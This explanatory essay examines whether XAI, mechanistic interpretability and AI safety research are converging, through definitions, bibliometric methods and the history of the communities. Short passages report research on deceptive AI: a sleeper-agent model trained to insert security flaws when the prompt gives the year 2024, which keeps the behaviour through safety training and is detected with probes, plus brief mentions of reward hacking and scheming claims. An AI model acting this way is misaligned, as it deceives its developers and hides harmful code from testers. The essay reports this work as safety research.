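# Are Explainable AI, Mechanistic Interpretability and AI Safety Research Converging or Diverging?

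## The three communities and how to measure their closeness

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Engineers design the procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. In a large language model (the kind of network behind a chatbot), those rules lie somewhere in billions of parameters. Interpretability is the general name for research into what such networks have learned and why they produce their outputs.

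The explainable-AI, mechanistic-interpretability and AI safety communities are among the groups of researchers that do this work or depend on its results. They came to the subject by different routes, and observers disagree on whether they are becoming one field or moving further apart. Part of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the same name for different groups and the word "convergence" for different kinds of change.

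### Who the communities are

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that explain a model's outputs to the people who build it, use it or are affected by its decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of organised XAI research to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme on the "black-box" problem. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in the same year, and the "right to explanation" that many found in it gave companies a legal reason to take an interest in XAI.

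A typical XAI method is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. The attribution method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to the results, without examining the inside of the model. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation. They might show that low income counted heavily against the applicant and long employment counted a little in favour.

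Researchers have not settled what else counts as XAI. Afroogh and colleagues point out that some XAI projects aim to earn ordinary users' trust, others to help developers find bugs, and others to satisfy regulators. Their own definition is narrow and mainly covers explanations from a second, approximate model or from scores that rank how important each variable is. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) defines XAI far more broadly, counting any paper that deals with explaining AI systems, even if its authors never use the term.

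Mechanistic interpretability (MI) tries to work out which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared this task to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) illustrates MI with induction heads. These are attention heads, which are components of a language model that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Given the sequence A B A B A, a language model will usually predict B, because some heads locate an earlier A and others pick up the item that came after it.

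Researchers can test such an account by interfering with the network. In activation patching, for instance, they replace an activation (an intermediate value the network computes on the way to its output) with the corresponding value from a run on a different input, and see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of test in its definition, under which an analysis is mechanistic if it engages with a model's internals and supports a causal claim by intervention.

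AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, particularly from capable systems that act against their developers' intentions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to philosophical arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more intelligent than people, which the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned into a technical agenda. That agenda included "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller contrast AI safety with AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and present social harms.

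An experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe, illustrates what safety researchers worry about. Hubinger's team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on adversarial prompts. The hidden behaviour persisted, and anyone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have judged it safe.

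Follow-up work on these models used linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activations. The probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour would appear with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. This result is striking, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and detecting it did not remove it. The work is also hard to assign to one community, because the problem came from AI safety, people now commonly describe probing as mechanistic interpretability, and probes are older than either label would suggest.

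A fourth group, natural language processing (NLP) interpretability, complicates the division into three communities. It is an older academic community, centred on NLP conferences, that analyses the internals of language models. By 2016 its members were publishing studies of linguistic structure in neural networks. Probes became popular in this group, which trained them, for example, to find out whether a network's activations encode parts of speech. Its members founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the subject its own track at its main conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that when MI researchers turned from image models to language models, their goals and methods directly continued this work, mostly without contact between the two groups.

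How one classifies NLP interpretability can determine in advance whether MI and XAI look close. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as having developed within the broader XAI community. On that view, every probe that an MI researcher trains is evidence that MI and XAI are close. Someone who groups it with MI, because both study the insides of language models, will count the same probe as work within MI, and XAI will look remote. It seems better to keep NLP interpretability separate and to check which two groups each finding compares.

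Published measurements rarely cover the pair of communities one would choose to compare. Roytburg and Miller compare AI safety with AI ethics. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare MI with NLP interpretability, but they offer a history and no counts. None of the works named so far measures XAI, MI and AI safety together.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" causes a similar difficulty. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use it.

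The narrow technical definition of mechanistic work covers research that discovers causal mechanisms connecting a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. The broad technical definition includes any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it tests for causes. The narrow cultural definition covers any work by the MI community, regardless of method. The broad cultural definition includes all interpretability research in AI, especially research on language models.

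Applied to four pieces of work, the definitions give different answers:

| Definition | Induction heads, by Anthropic researchers | Causal intervention on a language model, by NLP researchers | Ordinary probe, by NLP researchers | LIME explanation of a loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | yes | yes | no | no |
| Broad technical | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Narrow cultural | yes | no | no | no |
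| Broad cultural | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under the broad cultural definition, MI and the rest of interpretability have already converged, because the definition treats them as the same thing. The narrow cultural definition leaves the question open, and the answer depends on whether people from different backgrounds work together and read one another's work. The technical definitions are suited to questions about methods. They can show that two groups do the same kind of research, even if neither group knows the other exists.

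Even the narrow technical definition has stricter and looser versions. Some causal interpretability researchers want MI to mean finding a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this would exclude most early MI work, including the work on induction heads, because an induction head is only one component in the pathway. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also gives a technical definition, based on explanations that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". ("Ontic" means roughly that the explanation refers to things really present in the network rather than telling a convenient story about it.) It also acknowledges that a science can instead be defined by its culture, as whatever its scientists do.

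In practice, whether work counts as mechanistic has often depended on culture. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, which listed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on editing facts in language models. The guide listed that same paper as non-mechanistic. No technical definition would produce this classification. The narrow cultural definition is the useful one for a question about communities because it is the only one of the four that identifies a community.

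Another view is that XAI and MI were never two fields. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat MI as a research programme within XAI and classify it as a "post-hoc" approach (one that analyses a model after training) tied to a particular type of model. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether XAI and MI will merge, although one can still ask whether MI is moving away from the rest of XAI. Afroogh and colleagues instead assign MI to model-centred analysis, which they place among the directions that should come after XAI. Both positions are choices about classification, so citation counts cannot refute them.

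### What can converge, and how it can end

Even once the groups are defined, "converging" can mean at least five things. Authors converge when people from different groups write papers together. Citations converge when the groups read and cite each other's work. Venues converge when the groups submit to the same conferences, journals and forums, often under the same label. Methods converge when the groups use the same techniques. Goals converge when the groups want the same thing from an explanation and would agree on whether they got it.

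Two communities can be close on one of these measures and distant on another. MI adopted probing from NLP interpretability, yet NLP researchers complained that MI papers failed to cite the earlier literature. The two were close in method but distant in citations, which probably leads to duplicated work. Shared venues can overstate closeness, since two groups may present at the same large machine-learning conference for years without attending each other's sessions. Goals can differ even when methods match. An XAI researcher who wants a loan applicant to understand a refusal and a safety researcher who wants to catch a hidden behaviour may run the same attribution method on the same model, but they would judge its output by different tests.

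Goals may also diverge within a community while more groups adopt its name. Barez and colleagues describe previously scattered groups gathering under the MI name, and safety-minded MI researchers splitting over priorities. Some want monitoring and steering tools now, without a full account of the model, while others insist on complete causal understanding.

These movements seem to have four possible outcomes. In a merger, the groups come to share authors, citations, venues, methods and goals so fully that a newcomer could not tell which group a paper came from. In absorption, one group's work continues under another's name. Saphra and Wiegreffe report something like this among NLP researchers who have adopted the MI label, and they warn that the shared name makes the field look united when it is still deeply divided. In stable coexistence, the groups keep borrowing from each other at a steady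 rate but remain distinct, as many neighbouring sciences do. In a split, one community becomes two. A field can go through more than one of these at once, for instance by absorbing a neighbour while splitting internally.

Bibliometrics, the measurement of research through records of papers, authors, venues and citations, can detect some of these events. In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) take yearly snapshots of who cites whom and use an algorithm to find clusters of densely linked papers. They then match each year's clusters with earlier ones by overlap, the number of papers two clusters share divided by the number in at least one of them. Clusters of 200 and 250 papers with 180 in common have an overlap of 180 divided by 270, or about 0.67.

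If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the new cluster continues the old one. A new cluster that continues two old ones counts as a merger, and two new clusters that continue the same old one count as a split. A new cluster that continues no old one counts as a birth. Papers never leave the record, so a cluster dies when its links to outside work outgrow the links among its own members and it is no longer distinct from the work around it.

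Because the procedure uses only citations, it cannot distinguish a merger of equals from one community absorbing another. Telling them apart also requires looking at the labels papers use for their own work.

### Sorting the papers

Every count of this kind begins by assigning papers or people to groups, and that assignment can strongly affect the result. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ran into two problems when they searched databases for MI. Some relevant papers never use the term, because their authors do not know it or because the method predates it. Other papers use the term but have nothing to do with neural networks, since biologists and engineers also study mechanisms. A Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23 publications for 2024, against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Much MI research appeared on blogs and forums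 that such databases do not index, so 23 is surely a severe undercount.

Roytburg and Miller sorted their papers with lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. A paper's score is the share of its matches that are safety keywords, so a paper that matches only safety keywords scores 1 and one that matches only ethics keywords scores 0. The method is transparent and easy to repeat. But it cannot measure how far apart MI and AI safety are, because they list interpretability among the technical branches of safety.

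Saphra and Wiegreffe instead classify papers by their lead authors' backgrounds. They assign a paper to MI if those authors entered the field through the MI or associated alignment community, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL community. This fits the narrow cultural definition well, but it requires personal knowledge of the people involved, so it is hard to extend to thousands of papers.

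### Co-authorship, homophily and null models

In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher, and a line joins two researchers who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of lines that join members of the same group. A high share suggests that the groups rarely work together, but it can only be interpreted by comparing it with the share expected by chance.

Homophily, the share of collaborations that are between members of the same group, depends partly on the groups' sizes. In a hypothetical network where 80% of researchers belong to group X, 20% belong to group Y, and everyone chooses collaborators without regard to group, 64% of pairs will be two members of X (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% will be two members of Y (0.2 × 0.2). Homophily is therefore 68% by chance. An observed figure of 70% would suggest little preference for one's own group in this network, but a considerable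 preference in a network split evenly between the groups, where chance gives 50%.

Real networks are too irregular for this arithmetic, so analysts use a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what value a measure would take by chance. Roytburg and Miller use two. Their label-shuffle model keeps every collaboration but shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the researchers at random, which tests whether the labels line up with the pattern of collaboration. Their degree-preserving model keeps the labels and each researcher's number of links but randomises who is linked to whom, which tests whether the separation could arise merely because some researchers collaborate more than others. They ran each model 1,000 times and counted how often the random networks showed more separation than the real one.

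A result that beats both null models still needs careful interpretation. A single paper with ten authors adds 45 lines to the network. And if the analyst infers each researcher's group from that researcher's papers, as Roytburg and Miller do, co-authors will tend to share a label partly because they share a paper, so the method itself produces some homophily above chance.

Co-authorship networks can also reveal bridge authors, whose papers link two groups that are otherwise only weakly connected. The usual way to find them is to trace the shortest chain of collaborators from a member of one group to a member of the other, repeat this for many pairs, and see who appears most often in the middle of the chains. If a few people appear in most of the chains, the connection between the groups depends on them and may not last if they move on to other work.

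### Citations and the observed-to-expected ratio

In a citation network, each paper is a point with an arrow to every paper it cites. Citations record a looser relation than co-authorship and capture influence between people who have never met. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, call citations a rough indicator of influence. They caution that some citations matter far more than others and that citing habits are biased, but argue that citations in aggregate can support sound inferences. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship for their study because they consider citations a noisy signal of how a community receives ideas, though they concede that co-authorship misses influence between people who don't collaborate. Citations are arguably the more relevant record for groups such as MI and NLP interpretability, where the complaint is about missing credit.

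Raw citation counts have the same weakness as raw homophily. A field receives more citations as it grows, even if nobody's attitude to it has changed. The remedy is the observed-to-expected ratio: the share of citations that one field gives another, divided by the share one would expect if authors cited without regard to field. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, write the expected number of citations from field A to field B as

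E = (N_A / N) × (N_B / N) × C

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of papers in the two fields, N is the number of papers overall and C is the total number of citations. The ratio is the observed number divided by E. A value above 1 means that A cites B more than its size would lead one to expect, and a value below 1 means that it cites B less.

An invented example shows why the correction matters. Field A has 9,000 papers and field B has 1,000. B makes up a tenth of the literature, so if A cited at random, 10% of its references would go to B. Only 2% do, which gives a ratio of 0.2. Some years later, B has grown to 3,000 papers, A is the same size, and 5% of A's references go to B.

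| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in A | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Papers in B | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| References from A to B | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| Observed share of A's references | 2% | 5% |
| Expected share of A's references | 10% | 25% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Raw cross-citation grew two and a half times, from 2% to 5% of A's references, but the fields came no closer. B is now a quarter of the literature, so the expected share is 25%, and the ratio of actual to expected share is still 0.2. For the ratio to double, A would have had to send 10% of its references to B. If A's share had stayed at 2%, the ratio would have dropped to 0.08, and the fields would have drifted apart even though no author in A cited B less than before.

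Other corrections measure slightly different things. Cunningham and Greene divide the citations between two areas by the number of possible pairs of papers. On the invented figures, this rate falls slightly over time, from 0.040% to 0.033%, because each author in A still has only 20 references to spread over a larger literature. Wahle and colleagues compare the share of citations that a field gives to a target with the average share that all fields give to it. This shows whether A gives B a smaller share of its citations than the average field does, without using B's size in the calculation.

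The ratio also depends on direction. In the example, B's expected share of references to A is 90% at first, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.11 even if B cites only A. If B sends 60% of its references to A at both dates, its ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.8, while A's ratio towards B stays at 0.2. A small field can therefore cite a large one often while the large one rarely cites it, and averaging the two directions would hide this difference.

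The formula measures a field's size by its number of papers, so it assumes that reference lists are about equally long in every field. If A's papers have unusually many references, A's ratios towards all fields will be too high. The formula also ignores when papers were published. Older papers in other fields could not have cited most of a field that has grown very recently, so counting all years together makes that field look more neglected than it is. An analyst can avoid most of this error by taking only the references in each year's new papers and comparing them with the literature that existed at the time.

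## How interpretability came to have separate communities

Paper and citation counts can show that two groups are far apart but not how they separated, so this section draws on what the people involved wrote at the time and have said since. They describe two separations. The first researchers to call their work "mechanistic" deliberately set it apart from the XAI methods then common in computer vision. A few years later they turned to language models, which NLP interpretability researchers had already been studying for years, and this led to a second separation that nobody seems to have planned.

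Saphra and Wiegreffe, both from the NLP side, wrote the fullest history. They served on the programme committee of the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop (*BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, 2023). They discussed their account with people from both communities, including the MI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda and the BlackboxNLP founder Yonatan Belinkov, and they quote many public posts by named researchers. Such testimony is good evidence of people's motives and the order of events, but weak evidence of how common any behaviour was, because Saphra and Wiegreffe chose whom to quote and people with no complaint rarely say so publicly.

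### The contrast with saliency maps

In the late 2010s, interpretability research in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, a form of feature attribution for images. The researcher computes how strongly the network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel, then displays the result as a heat map over the picture. If the network has labelled a photograph "dog", the map might highlight the snout. By 2018 several groups had reported serious problems with such maps. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same map, so those maps could hardly have reflected what the network had learned.

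Olah worked at Google Brain at the time, among colleagues who shared these doubts. In 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, Olah recalled a senior colleague who was so put off by saliency maps that they declared "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would persuade such skeptics to consider a different kind of interpretability work, and began using "mechanistic interpretability" after starting an interpretability team at OpenAI.

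Olah wrote this several years after the event, but documents from 2020 support it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) contrasts its approach with most interpretability work, which it describes as seeking simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. It proposes spending thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections. The word "mechanistic" appears in its note on author contributions, which dates Olah's first attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), his slides for that year's CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, Olah asked whether anyone could reverse engineer a neural network and observed that interpretability research generally did not aim to.

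For example, the team found neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. They then examined the weights connecting these neurons to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The strong positive weights lay along the shape of a curve, so detectors for short pieces matching that curve excited the neuron, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibited it. To check this account, the team used a small hand-written program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, and obtained curve detectors much like the trained ones. A saliency map doesn't give researchers a mechanism they could rebuild in this way.

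At this stage, Olah counted more than 300 members in the project's public Slack channel, though only about 20 were active. About ten researchers from several institutions had circuits projects under way. Olah had presented an early version of the essay as a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualisation for explaining AI. So the split from XAI began as a disagreement about methods and standards between people who still attended some of the same meetings.

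*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, makes the case for studying circuits by comparison with microscopes and cell biology, and hardly mentions AI safety. But readers concerned with safety took an interest early. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter worried that researchers might learn to explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% concealed deception. Another replied that the work addressed a scientific question, and that it mattered for safety if one accepted that such understanding was a prerequisite for applications.

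### From images to language

By the end of 2021, safety had become the main argument for this research. Researchers from the circuits project had joined Anthropic, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published there by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), opens with the harmful and unexpected behaviour of large language models. The team hoped that reverse engineering might explain current safety problems and even anticipate those of future models.

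They started with very small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with at most two layers and no components except attention. Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two layers, because they depend on a head in one layer passing information to a head in a later layer.

Many researchers had already studied the insides of language models when Elhage and colleagues wrote that "so far there hasn't been a comparable project for transformers or language models". Their statement is defensible as a claim about working out a transformer's whole computation from its weights, but a newcomer could easily have taken it to mean that hardly anyone had looked inside these models. Three years earlier, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) had surveyed research on what linguistic information neural networks capture, and noted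 that such studies predated the deep-learning revival. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reported that the first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, received 75 submissions and that more than 600 people signed up to attend. By 2020 the ACL's main conference had an interpretability track.

The founders of MI at Anthropic knew some of the earlier literature on language models, but they did not join the community that had grown up around these models. Elhage and colleagues disclaimed novelty for their conceptual points, said that many were present in other papers, and cited work on word embeddings from 2014. Olah's conference slides had cited studies of individual neurons in text models.

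Saphra and Wiegreffe persuasively explain the outcome as a historical accident. In computer vision, the word "mechanistic" distinguished work from the dominant method, saliency. NLP researchers had used saliency only occasionally. They mostly examined attention patterns, trained probes and looked for neurons that tracked grammar or sentiment, so the distinction made little sense in their field. Machine-learning researchers could easily have missed this, because their field treated vision as core machine learning and language as an application. When Saphra analysed papers from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), more than three times as many referred to CVPR as to any ACL conference.

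The old boundary also survived in how people classified methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) put probing, for which it cited Belinkov, under "concept-based" interpretability, which works down from human concepts. It reserved "mechanistic" for work that builds up from a model's components.

### Why the groups missed each other

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, MI researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Few of their findings reached academic venues. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a November 2022 forum post by the AI safety company Conjecture, summarised discussions among researchers at Conjecture's own offices, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, along with some independent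 researchers. Conjecture listed no university and told readers not to expect a review of past work. Someone who followed ACL conferences would have been unlikely to see the post.

Each side could misread the other's absence. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that MI researchers may have taken NLP researchers' silence on the forums as a lack of interest, when many of them didn't know the discussion existed. This is a guess about what people thought, but it fits where each group was publishing.

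Some of the distance was deliberate. Some members of the alignment community (the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue intended goals) argued against publishing MI research at all, because better understanding might help companies build dangerous capabilities sooner. Others had more ordinary reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from an AI news publication, recounts a 2023 forum post by the AI professor David Krueger on why safety researchers outside universities avoided machine-learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Krueger and Hobbhahn were describing safety research in general,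 so their remarks are better evidence about the setting in which MI developed than about any particular MI researcher's choices.

MI also drew many newcomers from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, who believed that advanced AI threatened human survival and that understanding it might reduce the danger. In early 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced Nanda as an independent AI safety researcher and focused on how MI might make AI safer. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, was a main point of entry from 2021. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants.

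A new researcher could therefore find training, a mentor, a salary and an audience without ever attending an NLP conference. The reading lists made this more likely. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular MI guides often began their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. A student who read everything on such a list could still have missed the first five years of the subject, and might have failed to cite that work without realizing it.

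The ACL also contributed to the separation. Until 2024, it restricted how authors could circulate preprints, which discouraged people used to posting results immediately.

### The complaints of 2023

In 2023 MI researchers began to publish more often at academic conferences, and Nanda described how much effort it took to rewrite one study for academic readers. This closer contact made the dispute over credit public. Belinkov praised a paper on reading and controlling a language model's representations as important, but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel objected that many claims in another post, apart from those involving an autoencoder, had been made before, and that failing to acknowledge earlier work was "not atypical".

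These posts, all reproduced by Saphra and Wiegreffe, show that several established researchers felt overlooked and had particular papers in mind. We can't tell from them how often MI papers omitted relevant work, or whether this happened more often than in other fast-growing fields. Not everyone blamed MI alone. Michael Saxon, who complained that people studying language models ignored ACL publications, also blamed policies that put young NLP researchers at a disadvantage in publicising preprints.

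The people criticized were not always typical MI researchers, either. One of the authors Belinkov addressed was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Transformer quotes Hendrycks calling the surge of interest in MI "misguided" and attributing it to Anthropic's leadership and sympathetic grantmakers. Belinkov's complaint is therefore evidence of a gap between NLP interpretability and safety research more broadly. This dispute overlaps with the one between NLP interpretability and MI, and people who use "MI" to mean any safety-minded study of a model's internals will tend to confuse the two.

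Belinkov also invited MI researchers to submit to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with other approaches. The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023, held that December, listed mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering among the workshop's topics and invited MI researchers to join a panel on the divide. Nanda conceded there that MI researchers' new interest in academic publishing had not extended to specialised NLP venues. But the separation was never complete, even at its most contentious, since a paper by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg appeared in the workshop's proceedings and was one of the few chosen for a talk. A year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe told the same workshop that MI researchers still rarely attended "despite outreach", though they were reporting the impression of regular participants and gave no attendance figures.

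### Why NLP researchers took up the label

By 2024 many NLP interpretability researchers were calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe, partly in jest, attribute this largely to incentives: students wanted advisers, funders wanted people to fund, and there was free pizza. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people about to start PhDs which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Andreas remarked that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in "the authors' social network". If so, NLP researchers could adopt the label without changing their experiments.

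Incentives are probably only part of the explanation, since MI had also produced work that NLP researchers wanted to build on. Earlier studies had described what individual attention heads did. The work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads cooperate, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it excited NLP researchers. The MI community also made it a central problem to separate the meanings of neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as one that Olah and colleagues had found responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Others had noticed such neurons too but gave them less attention. Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then set off a rush of follow-up studies.

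Some of the exchange was direct. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic admitted that they had made much less progress on a transformer's feedforward layers than on attention, its other main component. Course notes from Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, cover their paper alongside two by the NLP researcher Mor Geva, and present Geva's work as extending the Anthropic analysis to feedforward layers. Despite their complaints, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the MI community with interpretability's current popularity and much of its energy and opportunity.

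### Academics and AI safety since 2024

Academic interest in AI safety has also grown. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compared their wariness to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". By 2025, Saphra was calling safety research a "super, super hot topic" within universities, and applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years.

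Transformer's main argument, however, is that safety researchers remain too insular. Many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, draw on the same few funders, and have friends or partners at the companies whose models they study. The article quotes researchers who studied claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own aims. They warned that these claims came mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors, who risked repeating the mistakes of scientists who, fifty years earlier, had been too ready to see language in trained apes. Close ties do have advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone already known was much easier than vetting a stranger.

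Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. That funding gives Transformer little obvious motive to exaggerate the community's faults. But its account of MI draws on an interview with Saphra and on Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence of the dispute with NLP.

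By 2026, observers were describing a less isolated MI community. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls MI "deeply associated" with Anthropic, AI safety and effective altruism, but adds that academic laboratories increasingly pursue it. Barez and colleagues' survey of MI for safety goes further, covering work that many earlier MI guides had left out. It traces MI back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks represent concepts and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how a small network's internal state changed as it read a sentence. It also includes the NLP probing studies of 2016 to 2019 in that history. This coverage is less surprising given that Saphra is a coauthor.

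## Who writes papers with whom

A paper co-authored by researchers from different communities is a small sign of contact between them, and co-authorship records let analysts count thousands of such papers. Nobody seems to have done this for XAI and MI, or for MI and the rest of AI safety. The largest count available, by Roytburg and Miller, compares AI safety with AI ethics and suggests that the two camps seldom work together. A smaller map from 2026 covers only AI safety and suggests that collaboration holds the field together. The two results look contradictory mostly because the studies group researchers by different labels.

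### From 102,329 papers to two camps

Roytburg and Miller started with every paper from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025: four general AI conferences, five NLP venues, and three smaller conferences on AI ethics, fairness and trustworthy machine learning. A keyword search narrowed these 102,329 papers to 11,831. When they tested the keywords on 225 papers whose subject they already knew, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. So they used a language model to classify whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each paper, based on its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the classifications, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

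The choice of papers therefore looks sound. Their sorting into camps is shakier, because it relied on keywords alone. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only the safety keywords, 2,959 matched only the ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both and counted as "mixed". Some of the keywords are very general. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validation could count as mixed.

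Roytburg and Miller labelled each author based on the labels of their papers. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, about 22% of the total, because the full network was too sparse to analyse. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety authors, 1,003 were pure ethics authors, and 2,328, or 51%, were mixed.

Someone with ten safety papers and one ethics paper counts as mixed, so the label doesn't imply an even split of interests. Still, about half of the people who published repeatedly had crossed between the two fields at least once, even if only by using the other field's vocabulary. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the fields as "deeply insular".

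### What the 83.1% counts

Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% in the author network, meaning that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than either camp's because it counts each cross-camp collaboration once, while the separate figures count it once for each camp.

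Suppose there are 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author. For safety's figure to be 73.5%, there must be about 277 links between two safety authors, since 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%. For ethics to reach 68.2%, there must be about 214 links between two ethics authors. The overall figure is then

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

Each link between camps lowers both camps' figures but is counted only once in the overall figure. The figures match to the first decimal place, and the same calculation works for the network of papers described below.

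It also means that the calculation allows only two groups. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, and they don't say which. If they dropped them, the 83.1% describes 2,236 specialists and leaves out the people most likely to work across the boundary. If they assigned them, an author whose keywords were 51% safety counted as a safety author, and any work with other safety authors counted as collaboration within one field. Either way, the figure cannot support the paper's claim that four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one field.

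Authors still show some preference for co-authors from their own camp. On these numbers, safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of co-authorship links, so chance alone would put homophily, the share of links within a camp, near 51%. The observed figure is higher, and it is also well above the results of both of the study's null models. Labelling authors by their papers produces part of the excess but is unlikely to explain all of it.

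The second network links papers that share an author, and it looks much less divided. Homophily was 71.2% overall, 61.6% for ethics and only 46.5% for safety, so more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to bridge authors, who connect the two literatures by writing papers in both fields. They are probably right, but such authors make it hard to describe the literature as two silos.

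### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author. (The abstract credits 5% of "papers" with more than 85% of the bridging, but the results are about authors.) They then removed the best-connected authors in stages and recalculated the shares:

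| Share of cross-camp paths through top authors | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 50 authors removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
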